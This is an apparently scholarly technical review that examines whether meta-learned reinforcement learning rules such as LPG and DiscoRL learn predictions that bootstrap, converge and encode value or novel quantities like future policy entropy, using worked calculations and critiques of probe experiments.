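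It is still surprising that y contains these values, because each agent's discount factor during discovery was either 0.995 or 0.99, so no agent's score depended on value at 0.95 or 0.9. The length of LPG's trajectories may explain this. Sherstan and colleagues convert a discount factor into a horizon with the formula 1/(1 − γ), which gives 200 steps for 0.995, 20 for 0.95 and 10 for 0.9. LPG's meta-network processes trajectories of 20 steps, so for states early in a trajectory, its input includes most of the rewards that matter at the lower discount factors. At 0.9, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.90 at 0.995. A target that depended on when a reward arrived within the trajectory could put short-horizon information into y without any bootstrapping.

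### Small worlds and good policies

LPG's tabular grid worlds measure at most 13 by 13 squares and contain a few objects. The held-out worlds tested whether the probe worked with new layouts, but not whether it would work in an Atari game, where returns have a different scale and a neural network produces y. An encoding of value that fits returns in small worlds might saturate or change shape elsewhere.

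In such simple worlds, a probe might also succeed by decoding something that is only correlated with value, such as distance to the nearest positive object. But LPG has no direct way to measure that distance, because the meta-network never receives the agent's position and gets information about an object only when the agent collects it. If the policy always leads away from an object, the trajectories contain no sign that the object is close.

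The possibility that y forecasts only positive rewards is harder to rule out. A near-optimal policy mostly avoids objects worth −1, so such a forecast would almost equal the true value. The two would differ more under a bad policy. If the agent is certain to collect a −1 on the next step and a 1 on the step after that, the value at a discount factor of 0.995 is −1 + 0.995 = −0.005, while the forecast of positive rewards is 0.995. Running the regression on random or deliberately poor policies would show which of the two y matches more closely. It would also make the probe's task depend less on the few movement patterns that good policies share.

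Fixing the policy was reasonable, since the true value would otherwise change while y was still moving towards it. The regression therefore measures what y contains after LPG has evaluated one policy for a while. In an ordinary lifetime, the policy changes and y lags behind it, so at a given moment y could combine information about several earlier policies.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence supports the claim that a probe can decode value from y for tabular agents with fixed policies in small grid worlds. But y probably contains more than value at the agent's own discount factor, because a probe can also recover values at lower discount factors from it. The remaining doubt is about how good the comparison probe was. This could be tested directly by collecting pairs of states with equal values at a discount factor of 0.995 but different values at 0.9, and checking whether y differs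 between them.

A looser version of the claim, that y contains only values at various discount factors, could still be true. A reviewer of Oh and colleagues' paper raised a similar objection, arguing that the meta-network's inputs implicitly force y to be roughly a value function and that LPG was closer to rediscovering known algorithms than to finding new ones. The inputs alone don't force this, since they also permit a visit counter. But the regression doesn't rule out the looser claim, because a value at any discount factor is still a summary of future rewards. Testing that claim would take a regression in the opposite direction, from values at many discount factors to y. Any part of y that those values failed to predict would be a candidate for content beyond value.

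If y contains more than the value at a discount factor of 0.995, it cannot be just another encoding of that value, but it could still encode something close to it. The embedding reduces y to a single number, which might be a weighted sum of values at several discount factors. Such a sum is itself a value under a different discounting scheme. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses such sums to approximate hyperbolic discounting. With equal weights on 0.995 and 0.9, for example, the reward of 1 after ten steps is worth 0.65, while the immediate reward of 0.951 is still worth 0.951, so one number could distinguish them. Comparing the embedding's output with values under different discounting schemes would test this more directly than a probe on all 30 entries of y.

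Nobody has written down such a code. The lack of one was an obstacle for Goldie and colleagues, who wanted a known algorithm from which a language model could start proposing replacements for LPG. They judged this impractical because y is categorical and the literature offered no suitable match. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) calls y a "bootstrap function", a generalisation of a value function whose properties LPG learns. This name does not specify the code. Finding it would require evidence about how ŷ depends on the reward and on the next state's prediction, which a probe on finished predictions cannot provide.

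## Whether the targets bootstrap and the predictions converge

Probing finished predictions shows what they contain but not how they were learned. Oh and colleagues claim that in LPG, the targets draw on the agent's later predictions, and that repeated updates bring the predictions to one stable answer. An update rule can have either property without the other.

The visit counter described earlier, with the target û = (1 + u)/2, approaches 1 from any starting point. It converges without bootstrapping, because its target depends only on the state's own present prediction. For the opposite case, take a state that always leads back to itself, so that u′ = u, and a meta-network that produces û = 2u′ − 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. If the agent moves all the way to each target, a prediction that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, while one that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. The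 target bootstraps, but the end point depends on the start. With û = 1 − u′, a prediction that starts at 0.2 jumps to 0.8, back to 0.2, and so on forever. (If the agent moves only halfway to the target each time, it settles at 0.5 immediately, so convergence can also depend on the step size.)

### Bootstrapping as a derivative

To test for bootstrapping, one can change the prediction at a later step t + k, keep the rewards, the actions and everything else in the trajectory the same, and recompute the target at step t. For a small change, this measures the derivative

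∂ŷ(t) / ∂y(t + k)

The target does not bootstrap if the derivative is zero for every k ≥ 1. The visit counter has a derivative of 0.5 at k = 0 and zero at all later steps. The TD target r + γv(s′) has a derivative of γ at k = 1 and zero at all later steps.

Many hand-written targets look further ahead. An n-step return adds up n rewards before it bootstraps:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv(t + n)

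The λ-return, which TD(λ) uses as its target, is a weighted average of such returns. *Learning to Mix n-Step Returns* (2017) gives the version for a trajectory that stops after n steps:

G^λ = (1 − λ)[G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + … + λⁿ⁻²G⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾] + λⁿ⁻¹G⁽ⁿ⁾

The estimate v(t + k) appears only in the k-step return, where its weight is γᵏ. Its weight in the λ-return, which is also the derivative, is therefore

- (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹γᵏ for k below n
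- λⁿ⁻¹γⁿ for k = n

The table gives some of these weights for LPG's trajectory length of 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.995.

| Steps ahead, k | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.905 |
| Sum over all 20 steps | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.905 |

At λ = 0.9, the weight falls steadily and then jumps about ninefold at the last step, because the final estimate replaces all the longer returns that the trajectory is too short to supply. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of GPU routines for computing such targets, computes the same result step by step. At the end of the trajectory, it applies the weights γ(1 − λ) and γλ to the same estimate, and they add up to γ.

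A learned rule can learn values without having a profile like any of these columns. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the λ-return is only one way to average n-step returns, and that any weights that sum to 1 are equally valid. A matching profile would not prove that a prediction is a value either, because the entropy forecast in the two-entry example has the same profile as the TD target, with a derivative of γ at k = 1 and zero beyond.

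When predictions are vectors, the derivative is a matrix, 30 by 30 for LPG's y and 600 by 600 for DiscoRL's, so an experiment has to summarise it by an overall size. That size depends on how the experimenter perturbs the prediction. Both meta-networks reduce each y to one number before using it, so a very small change to y matters only through its component in the direction that alters this number. For a random change of length 1, that component is typically about 0.18 in 30 dimensions and 0.04 in 600. A small measured effect may therefore mean only that the perturbation had a small component in that direction.

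### Perturbing DiscoRL's predictions

In a perturbation test of Disco57, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues changed the agent's predictions at later time steps and measured how much the present target moved. They plotted a curve for each of 16 trajectories and one for their mean. The later predictions strongly affected the target. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, describes this as an emergent bootstrapping mechanism.

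The separate curves are useful because the meta-network is nonlinear. A λ-return gives a prediction five steps ahead the same weight in every trajectory, but in the meta-network that weight can change with the rewards, the policy and the other predictions, so the mean may not describe any particular trajectory well. Sixteen trajectories are too few to include one from each of the 57 Atari games.

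The rule's bootstrapping horizon is the distance over which a perturbation still moves the target. It can't be longer than the trajectory, because the meta-network receives nothing else. The trajectories were 28 transitions long in Gaspard's experiments and 29 steps long in several of Luo's. On their project page, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues say that the predictions concern events on "moderate time-scales", which would fit a horizon of about this length.

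But a prediction can reflect rewards beyond the horizon of a single target. In the chain from A to B to C, the TD target had a horizon of one step, yet the estimate for A came to reflect a reward two states further on. Because the horizon describes only how the rule builds each target, testing how distant a reward the predictions can reflect would require moving a reward to various distances, letting the predictions settle each time, and seeing which ones change.

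The strength of the effect also needs to be compared with that in a meta-network with random weights. Such a network would normally have nonzero derivatives too, because its inputs include later predictions and its recurrent memory carries them back to earlier steps. It would therefore count as bootstrapping under the derivative test, but Gaspard's untrained meta-network produced agents no better than random play. Running the test before and after discovery would show how much of the targets' dependence on later predictions arose during discovery. An ablation would still be needed to determine whether that dependence helps agents learn.

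### Why LPG needed information from beyond its trajectories

The evidence for bootstrapping in LPG is less direct. Oh and colleagues did not perturb later predictions, and they inferred bootstrapping partly from the map in which large entries of y spread outward from rewards. The stronger reason to expect bootstrapping is that LPG updates agents every 20 steps, while some training episodes last up to 2,000 steps.

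At a discount factor of 0.995, the first 20 steps account for 9.5% of the value of a steady stream of rewards, because 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 0.095. A rule that used only the rewards in each 20-step trajectory would miss the other 90.5%.

The problem is more severe in the delayed chains among the training environments. The agent's first action determines whether it receives 1 or −1 at the end of the episode, up to 50 steps later. In a chain of 50 steps, the trajectory that contains the first action ends 30 steps before that reward. Most of these agents are tabular, so what they learn about the last states cannot spread to the first ones through a shared network. Without bootstrapping, the update for the first action would contain no information about whether it was right.

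With bootstrapping, information about the reward can move back through y by one trajectory per episode, much as it moved back by one state per episode in the chain from A to B to C. The third episode is the earliest in which it can change π̂ for the first action.

LPG did better than A2C, a hand-written actor-critic algorithm that bootstraps from a value function, on most of LPG's training environments. That would be hard to do by looking only 20 steps ahead, so LPG very likely bootstraps in some form. The result doesn't show how much weight the targets put on later predictions or how that weight is spread over the trajectory.

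### A target learned within one lifetime

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) designed a task to check whether a learned target would bootstrap. Their system, FRODO, adjusts its meta-network while one agent learns in one environment, instead of across many lifetimes. The meta-network outputs one number, G, as the target for the agent's value estimate v. In tasks where the agent acts, the difference G − v also scales the change in its policy, as π̂ does in LPG.

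In the toy tasks, an LSTM received the reward, the discount factor and v(s′) for each step, from the last step to the first. For Atari games, it also received the probability of the chosen action under the current policy and under the older policy that generated the data.

People determined the meaning of v more than that of LPG's y. The outer loss, which trains the meta-network, compares v with a conventional return after the agent's updates, so it favours targets that make v a good estimate of value. The experiments therefore test whether a network can learn how to bootstrap when the quantity to predict is largely fixed.

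The first task was Catch, in which a pellet falls from the top of a grid and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row. The agent receives 1 for catching the pellet, −1 for missing it, and no other rewards. It learned from three-step trajectories, which are shorter than the pellet's fall. The outer loss used the full return of the episode. The agent's return, averaged over ten runs, reached the maximum of 1, which is higher than the best possible result for an agent that looks three steps ahead.

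Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of learned bootstrapping, since v(s′) was the only input that could give the target information about a catch more than three steps away. The argument has a small gap because the policy was a neural network, and an agent that had learned to move under a low pellet might also move under a high one without any target for the earlier moves. Perturbing v(s′) and checking whether G changed would have closed this gap.

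The second task shows that converging to fixed predictions is not always desirable, because a rule that converged too firmly would be slow to adapt when the rewards change. An agent moves randomly left or right along five states and gets a reward when it steps off either end. The reward on the right is always 1, but the reward on the left switches between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. Without discounting, the true value of the leftmost state then changes between 1/6 and −2/3. FRODO's predictions had a lower mean squared error than those of TD(λ) at each of the six values of λ tested, and they adapted better after the switches.

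On Atari, Xu and colleagues gave the meta-network a hint about how targets should relate to each other. They added a consistency term to its loss,

c[r + γG(t + 1) − G(t)]²

which penalises it when the target at one step differs from the reward plus the discounted target at the next. If the difference is zero throughout a trajectory of n steps, the equations chain together into

G(t) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿG(t + n)

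This fixes how the rewards enter every target and leaves only the last target free. Consistency still doesn't guarantee bootstrapping, because the equation holds even if the last target is always 0, in which case no target depends on v. If the last target is v(t + n), the result is the n-step return.

On eight Atari games, learning was more stable and much faster with a weight of c = 0.1 than with c = 0, and scores were higher. A weight of 1 made the results significantly worse. The best rule therefore roughly followed the structure of a conventional return but could depart from it. Xu and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned target and V-trace, the hand-written target in the outer loss. The two differed substantially in every game but Pong, and the difference varied during training.

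LPG's regularisers contain no term for making targets consistent from one step to the next. If the targets are consistent, discovery produced that property because of its effect on return.

### Why TD learning converges and a learned rule may not

For an agent that stores its estimates in a table and follows a fixed policy, a short argument shows that TD learning converges. Take two tables, v₀ and v₁, and replace every entry in both with its average target, E[r + γv(s′)]. The expected rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel when one subtracts one new entry from the other:

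|new v₀(s) − new v₁(s)| = γ|E[v₀(s′) − v₁(s′)]| ≤ γ max|v₀ − v₁|

The largest disagreement between the tables shrinks at least by the factor γ in every round, which makes the update a contraction. If v₁ is the true value function, the update leaves it unchanged, because it satisfies the Bellman equation. So v₀ must approach the true values from any start. (Real TD learning works with sampled targets instead of averages, so it also needs step sizes that shrink in a suitable way.)

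The disagreement falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, but this can take 919 rounds at γ = 0.995. Longer targets contract faster because their weights on later estimates add up to less. For the 20-step targets in the table above, the weights add up to 0.957 at λ = 0.9 and 106 rounds are enough, while λ = 1 takes 46. *A Unified Approach for Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning with Eligibility Traces* (2018) writes the λ-return for unlimited trajectories as a mixture of repeated one-step updates. Since m one-step updates contract by a factor of γᵐ, the mixture contracts by a factor of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), which is 0.952 at γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.9.

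*Short-to-Long* (2026) analyses how far such targets can move when the estimates in them change on a fixed trajectory. The worst case is when all the estimates change by the same amount in the same direction, because the target then moves by that amount multiplied by the full sum of the weights. Measurements during training were consistent with this analysis, as targets drifted less between updates when the learners used a mix of discount factors than when all used 0.99.

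The guarantee weakens when a neural network replaces the table, because changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an error in a later estimate can then spread to earlier ones while the targets keep changing.

A learned rule may lack the convergence guarantee even with a table. The proof relies on the rewards cancelling and on later estimates having a total weight below 1. The rewards may not cancel in LPG, because its meta-network might let a reward change the target more under one prediction than under another. Nothing caps the derivative either, and the earlier rule û = 2u′ − 0.5 shows what can happen when it exceeds 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that LPG could in principle cycle or diverge. The softmax keeps each entry of y between 0 and 1, so the predictions can't grow without limit, but they could still cycle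 or settle at different end points.

Discovery does put some indirect pressure on the predictions to converge. If y depended mainly on its random starting values, π̂ would inherit that randomness and agents would tend to earn less. The behaviour of early rules suggests that this pressure mattered. With a randomly initialised meta-network, agents tended to diverge or become certain of their actions, so Oh and colleagues reset a lifetime whenever the entropy of its policy reached 0. Resets happened a few times early in discovery and eventually stopped as the rule improved. But the pressure applies only to situations that arise during discovery, and it is far from a proof of convergence.

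### Two starting points for LPG's predictions

LPG has no guarantee that its predictions converge, so Oh and colleagues tested convergence by experiment. They gave the prediction y two random initialisations, y₀ and y₁, let LPG update both for a fixed policy, and tracked the divergence KL(y₀ ‖ y₁), averaged over 128 grid worlds. The divergence fell until the two predictions were almost the same. The researchers concluded that a stationary meaning had emerged, although nothing in the method required one.

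LPG could have failed in a few of the 128 worlds despite this average, but not in many. Because a KL divergence is never negative, at most 12 worlds can have one more than ten times the average. The result is therefore good evidence that LPG removes most of the influence of the starting values in worlds of this kind.

The convergence test shows little about what LPG's predictions encode. A rule that set every target to the same flat distribution would pass the test perfectly and predict nothing. The visit counter and the entropy forecast would also pass, since the forecast contracts by γ just as a value estimate does. The regression described earlier excludes the flat distribution, because a probe could not have decoded values from a constant. Together, the two experiments show that y converges to something that depends on the environment and the policy and carries information about value.

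Two predictions can also agree while both are still changing. If a rule's targets changed with the agent's age, y₀ and y₁ could converge to each other and then drift together. This is unlikely in LPG, whose meta-network keeps no memory between updates, but it is a real possibility in DiscoRL because of the lifetime state. A convergence test for DiscoRL would need to measure how much each prediction drifts as well as the distance between them, once with the lifetime state running and once with it frozen. Luo has shown that it is practical to freeze the lifetime state while the agent keeps learning.

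The most serious limit is that the policy is fixed. In an ordinary lifetime, the early values of y influence π̂, π̂ changes the policy, and the policy determines which states the agent visits next. Two agents with different starting values can then end up with different policies, and their predictions need not agree even if LPG evaluates each policy perfectly. Gaspard's results for Space Invaders show that the same rule can lead to very different outcomes once the policy is free to change. Of five agents that learned from the same frozen meta-network, three scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. These results don't show a failure of convergence in y, because they are scores rather than predictions and the agents differed in their experience as well as their initial parameters.

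The grid worlds were also small, and random initial values may be an easier start than predictions left over from an earlier policy. A harder test would let y converge under one policy, switch to another, and check whether y converges to the same values as it would from random initial values.

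## What DiscoRL's predictions contain beyond values

A prediction that bootstraps and converges can still be a value estimate in an unfamiliar form. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues make the stronger claim that Disco57's predictions "capture novel semantics", such as the future entropy of the policy and events with large rewards. Their evidence is plots of the predictions during play, an analysis of gradients and a set of probes. How far it supports the claim depends on what "novel" means.

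### Three ways a prediction can be new

- A prediction is new to the agent if it contains information that the agent's other outputs lack. In DiscoRL these are the policy π, the action value q and the forecast p of the next policy.
- It is new to the field if no existing algorithm trains agents to predict the same quantity.
- It is new in form if the quantity is not an expected discounted sum of any signal, so that no general value function can express it.

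A forecast of the next reward would be new information for an agent that had only a policy and a long-horizon value. But reward prediction is already a common auxiliary task in reinforcement learning, and it takes a known form, a general value function with a discount factor of 0.

Whether a prediction is new in form depends on which signals are allowed, because any function of the state is a discounted sum of some signal. For any function f, if the signal on a step from s to s′ is f(s) − γf(s′), the discounted sum from s is f(s), because each −γf(s′) cancels the f(s′) of the next step. For example, suppose a chain runs from A to B to C and then ends, with γ = 0.9 and f equal to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The signals are then −0.33, 0.52 and 0.2, and their discounted sum from A is −0.33 + 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is f(A). Newness in form is therefore meaningful only if the signal must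 be something one can compute without already knowing the prediction, such as the reward, the entropy of the policy or an event on the screen.

Under that restriction, some quantities can't be written as a discounted sum of a function of the reward. One is the largest single reward still to come, which is 1 for a path with rewards 1, 1, 1 and also for a path with rewards 1, 0, 0. If γ is above 0, such a sum is equal on these two paths only if the function has the same value at 0 and 1, and then the sum is also the same for a path with no reward. If γ = 0, the sum ignores every reward after the next one.

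### Confidence before large rewards and decisive moves

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues first followed the predictions through stretches of play in two games. They summarised each prediction by its confidence, defined as its negative entropy. For a distribution over 600 categories, the entropy is 6.4 when all categories are equally likely, 3.9 when one category has half the probability and the others share the rest equally, and 0 when one category has all of it. Confidence is a useful summary because it doesn't depend on how a discovery run numbered the categories.

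In Ms Pacman, confidence often spiked shortly before a large reward. In Breakout, it spiked before moments when the policy strongly preferred one action.

An ordinary value estimate in the same format could also show such spikes. In the earlier two-entry example, y was (u, 1 − u), where u was the scaled value of the state. The entropy of that prediction is 0.69 at u = 0.5 and 0.33 at u = 0.9, so confidence rises as the value approaches the top of its range. Whether this produces a sharp spike depends on the discount factor. The table shows how the value of a single reward of 1 changes as the reward gets closer, for discount factors of 0.997, which Luo used for hand-written baselines, and 0.9.

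| Steps until the reward | Value at 0.997 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.914 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.9 |

Over these 29 steps, the long-horizon value rises by 9%, while the short-horizon value grows 21-fold. A spike before a reward would therefore barely appear in q but would be clear in a value with a lower discount factor. So the Ms Pacman result is decent evidence that the predictions are new to the agent, but not that they are new to the field, because researchers have trained agents on short-horizon values for years.

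Confidence can also rise because the targets vary less from visit to visit, whether or not they relate to reward. Suppose a state's target is (0.9, 0.1) on half of the visits and (0.1, 0.9) on the other half. The prediction settles at (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69, although each target has an entropy of only 0.33. When Ms Pacman is one step from a ghost she can eat, there is little doubt about what happens next, so a prediction about almost anything could become more confident. The same is true in Breakout when the ball is close to the paddle. The confidence plots show when the prediction becomes sharp but not which categories it favours, so they can't distinguish a forecast of reward from a future that has become easy to predict.

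The plots also don't show the error rate. Spikes that precede 15 of 20 large rewards would still be a poor forecast if the same stretch of play contained 100 spikes. The probes described below are better suited to measuring errors because they score every time step.

### Sensitivity to distant enemies in Beam Rider

The gradient analysis used the size of the gradient to measure how much each output would change if a small patch of the image changed slightly. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues drew contours around the areas with large gradients in Beam Rider, a shooting game in which enemies approach the player's ship from the far end of the screen. The learned predictions were most sensitive to distant enemies, the policy to nearby enemies, and the value to the scoreboard.

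This fits the idea that the predictions concern events some way ahead. A nearby enemy affects the agent's next action, while a distant one affects what the agent will have to do, or can earn, a little later. The outputs respond to different parts of the input, which again suggests that y and z add new information.

Ordinary value functions learned by hand-written algorithms had already shown sensitivity to distant objects. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an agent for the driving game Enduro whose network has one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the alternatives. The value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage stream responded when a car was immediately in front.

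In Enduro, one value function responded to both the horizon and the score, whereas in Beam Rider the learned predictions responded to the distant objects and the value to the score. The predictions y and z may have taken over part of what a value function would otherwise track. A single game cannot confirm this, particularly since the two games look different and the agents learned by different rules.

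The meta-network's inputs also limit what the finding can mean. Because the meta-network doesn't receive the screen, it cannot directly tell an agent to predict the position of an enemy. A distant enemy can influence y because it foretells something that the meta-network does receive, such as a reward or a change in the policy, within the next few dozen steps. (There is a loophole, since the agent's outputs depend on the screen and could carry information about it back into the targets.)

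A small gradient also doesn't show that an output lacks information about an input. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If a prediction encodes a nearby enemy with probability 0.99 and a distant one with probability 0.5, its gradient may therefore be about 25 times smaller for the nearby enemy.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects claims that earlier papers made from maps of this kind, including the claim that a baseline agent in Pacman focused on the area in front of it and on the score. It argues that such maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for establishing them, and that researchers should test the hypotheses by changing the scene. In Beam Rider, this would mean moving one distant enemy while leaving the nearby enemies and the score unchanged, then comparing the changes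 in y, π and q. If y then forecast a different reward or policy, the experiment would also show what y uses the distant enemy to predict.

### Probes on ten Atari games

The most systematic evidence comes from probes. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues recorded agents on ten Atari games and trained neural networks to predict the policy's entropy at future steps and whether a large reward was coming, using the learned predictions, the policy or the value as input. They used fivefold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth has served as the test.

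For entropy, which is a continuous quantity, the score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

This score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the mean. For large rewards, the score was accuracy, the share of cases the probe classified correctly. Probes predicted both quantities better from the learned predictions than from the policy or the value.

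Accuracy can be misleading when events are rare. If a large reward follows 5% of the time steps, a probe that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate. This baseline is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their ranking, but the size of the difference between inputs is hard to judge. For example, an improvement from 95% to 97% would remove two fifths of the errors.

The ranking shows that the learned predictions outscore each alternative on its own, but not that they add information to the alternatives combined. Suppose the target is a + b, where a and b are independent with equal variance, and the policy reveals only a while the value reveals only b. A probe on either output has an R² of 0.5, and a probe on both has an R² of 1. A learned prediction with an R² of 0.8 would outscore each output alone, even though the policy and value together already determine the target. To test whether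 y and z add information, one could give a probe all of the agent's other outputs and measure how much its score improves when y and z are included.

Another output, p, predicts the next policy, so it is the obvious alternative for forecasting entropy. Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability, and p predicts that it will then choose between two actions with equal probability after going left but be certain of its action after going right. The entropies are 0.69 and 0, so the expected entropy one step ahead is 0.35. This calculation is exact if the game has no randomness and p is accurate. A comparison with only the policy and the value omits p, and that omission could matter a great deal at short range. Further ahead, p is less useful because it covers only one step, though entropy at neighbouring steps is often similar.

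### The width of the predictions

The learned predictions also had the advantage of size. An Atari policy has at most 18 entries and a value estimate reduces to one number, whereas y has 600 entries and z has 600 for every action. Their probes were larger as well. For example, a first layer of 128 units needs 2,304 weights for 18 inputs and 76,800 for 600. A larger probe can fit more complicated relations, and a wider input can carry more information that it wasn't trained to carry.

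The second danger was small in the LPG experiment because the agent was tabular. A DiscoRL agent on Atari computes all its outputs from shared layers of a neural network that processes the screen. Even 600 random combinations of the signals in those layers would probably contain enough information about the positions of the ball or the ghosts for a probe to predict whether a reward is near and whether the policy will be decisive. So y and z might outperform the policy partly because they have more outputs, and only partly because of their targets.

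The number of entries is still a crude measure of how much information an output can carry. Luo found that agents learning Catch under Disco103 effectively used only 2.22 of the value output's 601 bins. This figure is the exponential of the entropy of the average predicted distribution, so two predictions that are each certain of a different bin count as two bins. Changing how the bins represent value reduced the figure to 1.47. The scores were 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect play. Catch has small rewards, and predictions for Atari games would spread over more bins, but the result shows that agents with nearly the same behaviour can differ in how many bins they use. The same calculation for y and z would show how many of their 600 categories agents effectively use. It would not determine how much information a probe can extract, because a probe can also use tiny differences in categories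 with very low probability.

One more direct comparison would give a probe all 601 bins for each action instead of a single value. That would match the width, although the bins don't represent a full distribution of returns. Each target is a single number split between two bins, so any wider spread in q reflects variation in that number or prediction error. Another would use 600 random combinations of the agent's hidden signals. If y and z still outperformed those combinations, the targets would be the likely reason, because width and access to the screen would be the same.

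### What the hand-written outputs leave to discover

Because q already estimated value, estimating it again in y and z would have added little, so it is not surprising that they differ from the value. The difference also doesn't show that the discovered algorithm would have done without values if q had not been built in.

LPG's agents had no q, and their y carried information about value. The learned predictions in DiscoRL, which does have q, look less like a value estimate. This difference would be expected if q already covers value, leaving the learned predictions to encode other things. But the systems also differ in the size of the meta-network, the training environments and the kind of agent, so the comparison is only suggestive. Discovering one rule with q and another without it, on the same games, would isolate the effect of q. If y became value-like only when q was missing, then what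 the learned predictions add for the agent would mostly depend on which outputs people had already provided.

Comparisons with other hand-made predictions would test newness to the field. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several that researchers have used as auxiliary tasks, which train an agent's shared layers by giving it something extra to predict:

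- the immediate reward, given the state and action
- whether the episode is about to end
- values over several horizons at once
- random features of later observations

The first and third come close to "a large reward is coming". A general value function is an even closer match if its signal is 1 when the reward exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of about 0.9. Successor features could include the same signal as an entry. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues did not compare Disco57's predictions with any of these, so their results can't show that y and z contain information that known methods would miss. A suitable test would train an agent on a few such predictions and run the same probes on them.

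Large-reward events are not evidence of a new form either, because a discounted sum of threshold crossings can express them. A more informative test would compare states that lead to one large reward with states that lead to several. A discounted sum would normally be higher before several large rewards, but the probability of at least one and the size of the largest could be the same in both cases. If a stable readout of y did not distinguish the two cases, a sum over every crossing would be a less likely description of it. The result would still be consistent with a sum that stops at the first large reward, which is also a general value function if the discount factor can drop to 0 at that point.

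### Future entropy as a kind of value

Future policy entropy seems a more exotic thing to predict than reward. A value function describes what the environment will pay, while this quantity describes how undecided the agent itself will be. It is nonetheless an established part of reinforcement learning. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) presents an algorithm that maximises reward and entropy together. With α as the weight on entropy and H for the entropy of the policy, the quantity it adds up from each state onward is

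E[(r₁ + αH₁) + γ(r₂ + αH₂) + γ²(r₃ + αH₃) + …]

The entropy enters this sum exactly as a reward would. We can recover the discounted entropy by subtracting the ordinary value from the sum and dividing by α. On the chain from A to B to C, an agent that acts at random only in B has an ordinary value of 0.81 at A and a discounted future entropy of 0.9, with the entropy of a random choice scaled to 1. With α = 0.2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.99, and (0.99 − 0.81)/0.2 = 0.9 recovers the discounted entropy.

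So a prediction of future entropy need not be new in form. Soft Actor-Critic already uses entropy, but combines it with reward instead of having the agent predict it separately. A separate prediction would let an update rule treat states that are likely to lead to reward differently from states in which the agent's policy will still have high entropy. DiscoRL may differ from older methods in this way, but the probes cannot establish that it does, because they show that entropy can be decoded from y and z, not that either output represents it.

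In Breakout, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away, so the policy may be close to random then and become decisive as the ball comes down. A probe could therefore forecast entropy very well from a prediction of the time until the ball reaches the paddle, or from a short-horizon value if returning the ball soon leads to a reward. To distinguish these from a prediction of entropy itself, one could find or create states in which the ball is equally close but the policy differs in how decisive it will be. For example, one could keep the game and the agent's shared layers fixed, force the policy to act at random whenever the ball is near, and let the rule update only y and z. A prediction of entropy would then rise before the ball arrived, while a prediction of the ball's arrival would not change.

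Disco57's predictions probably contain something that its policy and value do not. The plots, gradients and probes all support this, and the short-horizon calculation explains why a long-horizon value would miss such events. But none of the findings shows a quantity that is new to the field or new in form.

### Learned questions whose form is known

In the earlier system of Veeriah and colleagues, a question network learned the cumulants, but every prediction was still a discounted sum, so the system could not learn a new form of prediction. The question network took observations from the next few steps as input, while a separate answer network made the predictions from past observations alone. Meta-gradients adjusted the question network so that learning the answers would help the agent with its main task.

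The signal behind each prediction remains unknown. Veeriah and colleagues used 128 signals, called cumulants, in most of their experiments and passed each one through a function that keeps it within fixed limits.

In the main test, the layers that process observations learned only from the prediction tasks, and the policy and value function could use only the features those layers produced. With learned questions, agents reached optimal policies in two small navigation worlds. In one, the agent had to collect two objects in the right order, for rewards of 1 and 2. Random questions and predicting the next reward led to notably worse policies in both worlds. On Atari, agents with learned questions performed comparably to IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent, after 200 million frames, while agents trained with hand-made tasks learned almost nothing.

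Two further experiments varied the number of questions and the number of agent updates the meta-gradient ran through. With only two questions, agents in the object world stayed far from optimal behaviour. With 128, they could reach it but learned more slowly than with a moderate number. When the meta-gradient ran through only one or two updates, the resulting features were too poor for the policy to do anything meaningful. More updates generally improved results, though 50 did worse than 25.

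When the main task also trained the shared layers, the benefit was less consistent. Veeriah and colleagues tested learned questions on the ten Atari games where pixel control, a hand-designed task about changes in the image, had improved most on IMPALA. The learned questions brought large gains on six games, small gains on two and losses on two.

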